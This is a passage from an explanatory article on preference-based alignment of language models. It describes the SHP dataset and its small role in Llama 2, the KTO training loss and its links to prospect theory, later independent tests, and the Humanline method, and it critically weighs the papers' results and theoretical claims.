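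A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data, predicted the preferred comment 72.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so votes carry a signal that models can learn. The Hugging Face documentation lists several limits of the data. A preferred comment isn't necessarily true, and most comments cite no sources. Voters can see the current score, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the result may differ from what people would choose independently. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, Western and English-speaking.

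Comment length is another problem. Zhang and colleagues found that SHP contained 0.117 bits of usable information about the preferred comment for the small model T5-base, and that the difference in length alone provided 0.066 bits. A longer answer may be more helpful, but a model can also learn to write longer answers that are no more helpful. When the researchers removed pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, the trained model's average response fell from 109 words to 57, with almost no loss of accuracy.

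### SHP and Llama 2

On his home page, Ethayarajh describes SHP as "the only dataset not from Meta/OpenAI/Anthropic" that Meta used to post-train Llama 2, its widely used 2023 language model. Post-training is the work done on a model after its initial training on text, including alignment. Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), contradicts him. It lists these preference datasets:

| Dataset | Comparisons |
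|---|---|
| Meta's own data | 1,418,091 |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 |

SHP is one of three preference datasets in the table that came from outside the three companies, along with StackExchange and Synthetic GPT-J. Meta used about a fifth of SHP, which made up 2.6% of the comparisons. The StackExchange data was almost 14 times as large as that portion.

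Meta used these comparisons to train *reward models*, which score responses so that developers can train the main model to produce better ones. It started with outside data while it collected its own, then kept using the outside data because it saw no harm and thought the variety might help. Meta did not test SHP's contribution separately, so the dataset's effect on Llama 2 is unknown, though it was probably small.

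Meta also tested the 3-billion-parameter model trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The model chose the preferred response 75.7% of the time on SHP but 52.8% on Meta's own helpfulness test, barely better than chance. On Anthropic's harmlessness data it scored 34.2%, so it usually favored the response that people had judged more harmful. This result supports the earlier warning from SHP's creators against using the dataset to reduce harm.

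Researchers were still using SHP in 2026. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) tests an alignment method on 1,000 SHP examples, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP data from the forums on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. Ethayarajh also used SHP as part of the training data for KTO.

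## Experiments on training language models with feedback

SHP, like most preference data, consists of pairs, but a customer using a chatbot normally sees only one answer and either likes it or doesn't. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, the post announcing KTO, Ethayarajh pointed out that companies have plenty of feedback on single responses. For example, they can mark a customer conversation as desirable if it led to a sale and undesirable if it didn't. These labels cost little to collect, but they are crude, since a misleading answer can also produce a sale.

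In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed how to train a language model on labels that mark each output as desirable or undesirable. They used prospect theory to explain why the method works, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method.

### Training on pairs

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on preference pairs. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores. This process is often unstable, and it is slow because the model has to keep generating text.

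Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses two copies of the language model, one in training and one that stays as it was at the start, the *reference model*. The reward of a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

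DPO loss = -log σ( β [r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)] )

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model drifts from the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so DPO can't use a response that isn't paired with another.

### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

Prospect theory describes how people make decisions under uncertainty. Offered an 80% chance of $100, a person may prefer a certain $60, although the gamble is worth $80 on average. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a *value function* to people's choices between money gambles:

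v(z) = (z - z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = -2.25 (z₀ - z)^0.88 for losses

The outcome is z, and z₀ is the reference point that separates gains from losses. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. Both numbers are medians, and individuals differ.

Ethayarajh and his coauthors replaced the dollars with the reward r. They call a training objective a *human-aware loss* (HALO) if, apart from a constant, it is the average over the data of

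± v( r(x, y) - E[r(x, y′)] )

The second term is the reference point, the expected reward of some set of comparison responses y′. The function v must never decrease and must be concave for gains, meaning that each further gain counts for less. The paper proves that DPO and PPO's clipped objective both meet these conditions. In DPO, the rejected response supplies the reference point.

The definition is much looser than prospect theory. It doesn't require loss aversion, for example, so qualifying as a HALO is weak evidence that a method imitates human judgment. The authors say the name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods and isn't meant to suggest that a simple formula fully understands people.

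Ethayarajh and his coauthors compared two human-aware losses (HALOs), DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that aren't HALOs. The HALOs did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The simplified PPO used no learned rewards, only +1 for a preferred response and -1 for a rejected one, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest. This suggested that labeling each response as good or bad might be enough to train a model.

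### The KTO loss

KTO gives each response its own loss:

desirable: λ_D [1 - σ(β(r - z₀))]

undesirable: λ_U [1 - σ(β(z₀ - r))]

- r is the same log-ratio as in DPO.
- z₀ is the reference point. In theory, it is the average reward of the model's own responses, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model (the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence).
- β controls how quickly the curve flattens as a reward moves away from z₀.
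- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable responses.

The logistic function replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, which made training numerically unstable. It keeps the same S shape, concave for gains and convex for losses.

Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, the reference point is 1, and a response has a reward of 5, which means the model gives it about 148 times the probability that the reference model does. The reward exceeds the reference point by 4. Multiplying this by β gives 0.4, and σ(0.4) is 0.60. If the response is desirable, the loss is 1 - 0.60, or 0.40. If it is undesirable, the loss is 1 - σ(-0.4), or 0.60. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones.

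The reference point, z₀, discourages the model from making all sorts of responses more likely along with the desirable one, because z₀ then rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Calculating z₀ exactly would require slow sampling, so KTO uses a biased estimate that takes much less computation. It matches prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averages the rewards, and replaces a negative average with zero. The authors defend this estimate by arguing that people also judge by whatever they have seen recently.

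By default both weights are 1, so KTO is not loss-averse unless the developer changes them. The weights' main use is to correct for imbalanced data. The paper recommends keeping the ratio of λ_D × (number of desirable examples) to λ_U × (number of undesirable examples) between 1 and 4/3. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 13.33. The paper misprints the upper limit as 10.33 in one place, but its experiment uses 13.33.

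### Results from 2024

The main experiments used Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, which are all long out of date. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on SHP and two other preference datasets, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable response. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the datasets' preferred answers.

After the usual *supervised fine-tuning* (training on example answers), KTO performed about as well as DPO. Without this step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models trained without it tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

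KTO also worked well with imbalanced data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. Most of the remaining responses were no longer paired, which shows that KTO's performance didn't depend on pairs.

In a human evaluation of another model, Mistral-7B, annotators preferred answers from the KTO-trained version to those in the dataset in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for the DPO-trained version. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, at 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO. GPT-4's judgments matched individual human judgments only about two-thirds of the time.

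The most striking result came from one version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. The authors also changed parts of the KTO loss and tested each version on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
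| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, concave curve as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable responses count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO's advantage in mathematics was unusually large. It led by less than a point on tests of general knowledge and programming, and it scored 31.2 to DPO's 36.5 on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test.

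The S-shaped curve clearly helped on these two tests, but counting undesirable responses double, close to the median human loss aversion of 2.25, lowered both scores. If KTO worked because it resembled human psychology, a closer resemblance should have helped, or at least done no harm. The paper acknowledges that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

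### Noisy labels and majority opinion

The S shape has a more ordinary explanation. DPO updates the model most on the pairs it gets most wrong. KTO's updates shrink towards zero when a reward is very far from the reference point in either direction, so it largely ignores extreme cases. This helps if many of them are mislabeled, as they may be in SHP, but if they are correct and difficult, the model fails to learn from them (underfitting). *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests reducing this risk with a lower β and more passes through the data. It also suggests that DPO should work better when preferences are clean and consistent, and concludes that no single loss is best everywhere.

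DPO and KTO also differ when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. With β at 0.1, the best possible DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model favored B by more than about 58 to 1, the DPO model will still usually give B, the minority's answer. The best possible KTO model with equal weights always gives A.

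Always siding with the majority is a questionable advantage, and the paper warns that it conflicts with many theories of fairness. The people who supply feedback are also unrepresentative of the population, so a developer may train a model to suit a narrow group without noticing. If everybody uses that model, their preferences may become more alike. The default version of KTO therefore doesn't solve the problem of "monolithic" alignment that Ethayarajh criticizes. He hopes cheap labels will make it practical to collect feedback from neglected groups and train different models for different users.

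### Tests and uses by other researchers

The best independent support for KTO comes from image generation. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures, in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024). They tried concave, convex and S-shaped curves, and the S-shaped curve worked best. In a user study, people preferred the resulting images to those from a DPO version of the same model. Automatic scoring mostly favored KTO too, but its win rate was 78.4% with one scoring method and 51.6% with another. In synthetic experiments, the researchers also tailored a model to one user's tastes, which is closer to the variety Ethayarajh wants.

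*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) tests whether different training objectives reduce to the same underlying form. Several DPO-like methods do, and two of them, SimPO and ORPO, are equivalent. KTO does not, so it differs from DPO in more than notation, though this doesn't make it better.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) puts 51 training methods, including KTO, into one framework where supervised runs differ only in the loss. The study finds that rankings can reverse as models get larger, so KTO's lead on a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 does not reliably predict its rank on a much larger one.

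Researchers still use KTO as a standard point of comparison. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), for example, compares it with DPO, ORPO and reward-model training on unfamiliar kinds of data. Others build on it:

- *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends training without pairs to a different type of language model.
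- *ToolRec* (2026) applies KTO to suggesting queries in assistants that run on a user's device.
- *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to computer code.
- *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) considers it alongside DPO for translating historical manuscripts, and recommends it when undesirable responses are noisy or lack partners.

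Ethayarajh calls KTO an industry standard and the most popular option for unpaired and imbalanced feedback. These papers show that KTO is well established in research, but they don't measure how many companies use it.

### Humanline

DPO and KTO are normally *offline* methods, which train on a fixed set of responses. In *online* alignment, the model keeps generating new responses and learns from feedback on them. After the KTO paper, researchers increasingly found that online training gives better results, though it is slower and more expensive. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) offered a psychological explanation for the better results and a cheaper alternative to online training. Liu and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2026.

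Their explanation uses a part of prospect theory that the KTO paper had set aside. People distort probabilities as well as values, giving too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to moderate ones. In one example, a gamble pays $50 with a probability of 60% and $100 with a probability of 20%, but a person might treat these probabilities as 50% and 30%. Liu and his coauthors argue that training data should match what people *perceive* a model as able to produce. New responses from the current model come closer to this than old responses from another model.

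Humanline makes two changes to an existing training method:

- *Syncing*: every few steps, the reference model receives a copy of the current model's weights. The copying happens just before the current model's next update, so the reference model stays slightly behind.
- *Clipping*: before calculating the loss, the method limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or word piece). The default limits are 0.22 and 4.48.

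The researchers applied these changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for answer length:

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
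| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

Online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as good as offline training by this measure, and Humanline closed the gap. For GRPO, Humanline also took less than a sixth of the time that online training did. For KTO, however, it closed the gap only when win rates were corrected for answer length. Without the correction, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online KTO reached 19.5%. The correction is reasonable because judges tend to favor long answers, and the Humanline model wrote the shortest answers of the three KTO versions.

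In mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Humanline scored 59.3% on the MATH500 benchmark, the same as online training, while generating new data 64 times less often. Each round produced 64 times as much data, so the total was unchanged. The potential saving comes from running data generation and training at the same time.

### Does human perception explain the gain?

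In the paper's main theorem, Liu and colleagues prove that the clipping already used in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a rule they devised, which rejects tokens at random in a way that imitates distorted perception. The rule draws its random threshold from a Beta distribution. Deriving the rule from prospect theory requires one of the distribution's two parameters to be 1 and the other to be at most 1, but the proof obtains ordinary clipping by letting both grow to infinity, so that the threshold becomes a constant. The link between clipping and psychology is therefore weaker than the theorem makes it sound, because ordinary clipping lies outside the range of parameters that describes human perception.

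Another difficulty is that most of the improvement in the experiments comes from syncing, while the theorem covers clipping. Clipping alone performed no better than ordinary offline training, though it was still needed to close the gap fully.

Syncing has a psychological rationale, since people judge outcomes against current expectations, which change over time. It also has a technical one, since a fixed reference model ties the model in training to its starting point, and updating the reference lets the model move further from it. Another syncing scheme, which copied the weights after an update and only every 1,024 steps, did much worse. In the mathematics experiment, syncing at every step made training collapse, so the researchers had to space the syncs at least 12 steps apart.

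Data quality also limits the method. The researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with DPO on two offline datasets that had the same prompts but responses from different models. With Humanline, the length-corrected win rate was 67.5% on one dataset and 56.3% on the other, compared with 66.5% for online training. Humanline improved on plain offline training with both datasets but matched online training with only one. The researchers therefore call their result an empirical regularity, not a guarantee, and acknowledge that a theory about gambling with money may not apply to text.

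In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model released in 2026, combined online and Humanline alignment. Their technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes similar techniques. The developers periodically updated the model that generated training data, and they ignored tokens whose probability ratio fell outside set limits. But they discarded responses from versions of the model that were too old, whereas Humanline is meant to make such data usable. The report compares the clipping to another method, IcePop, and cites neither Humanline nor KTO. It gives no evidence that the developers took the idea from Humanline.
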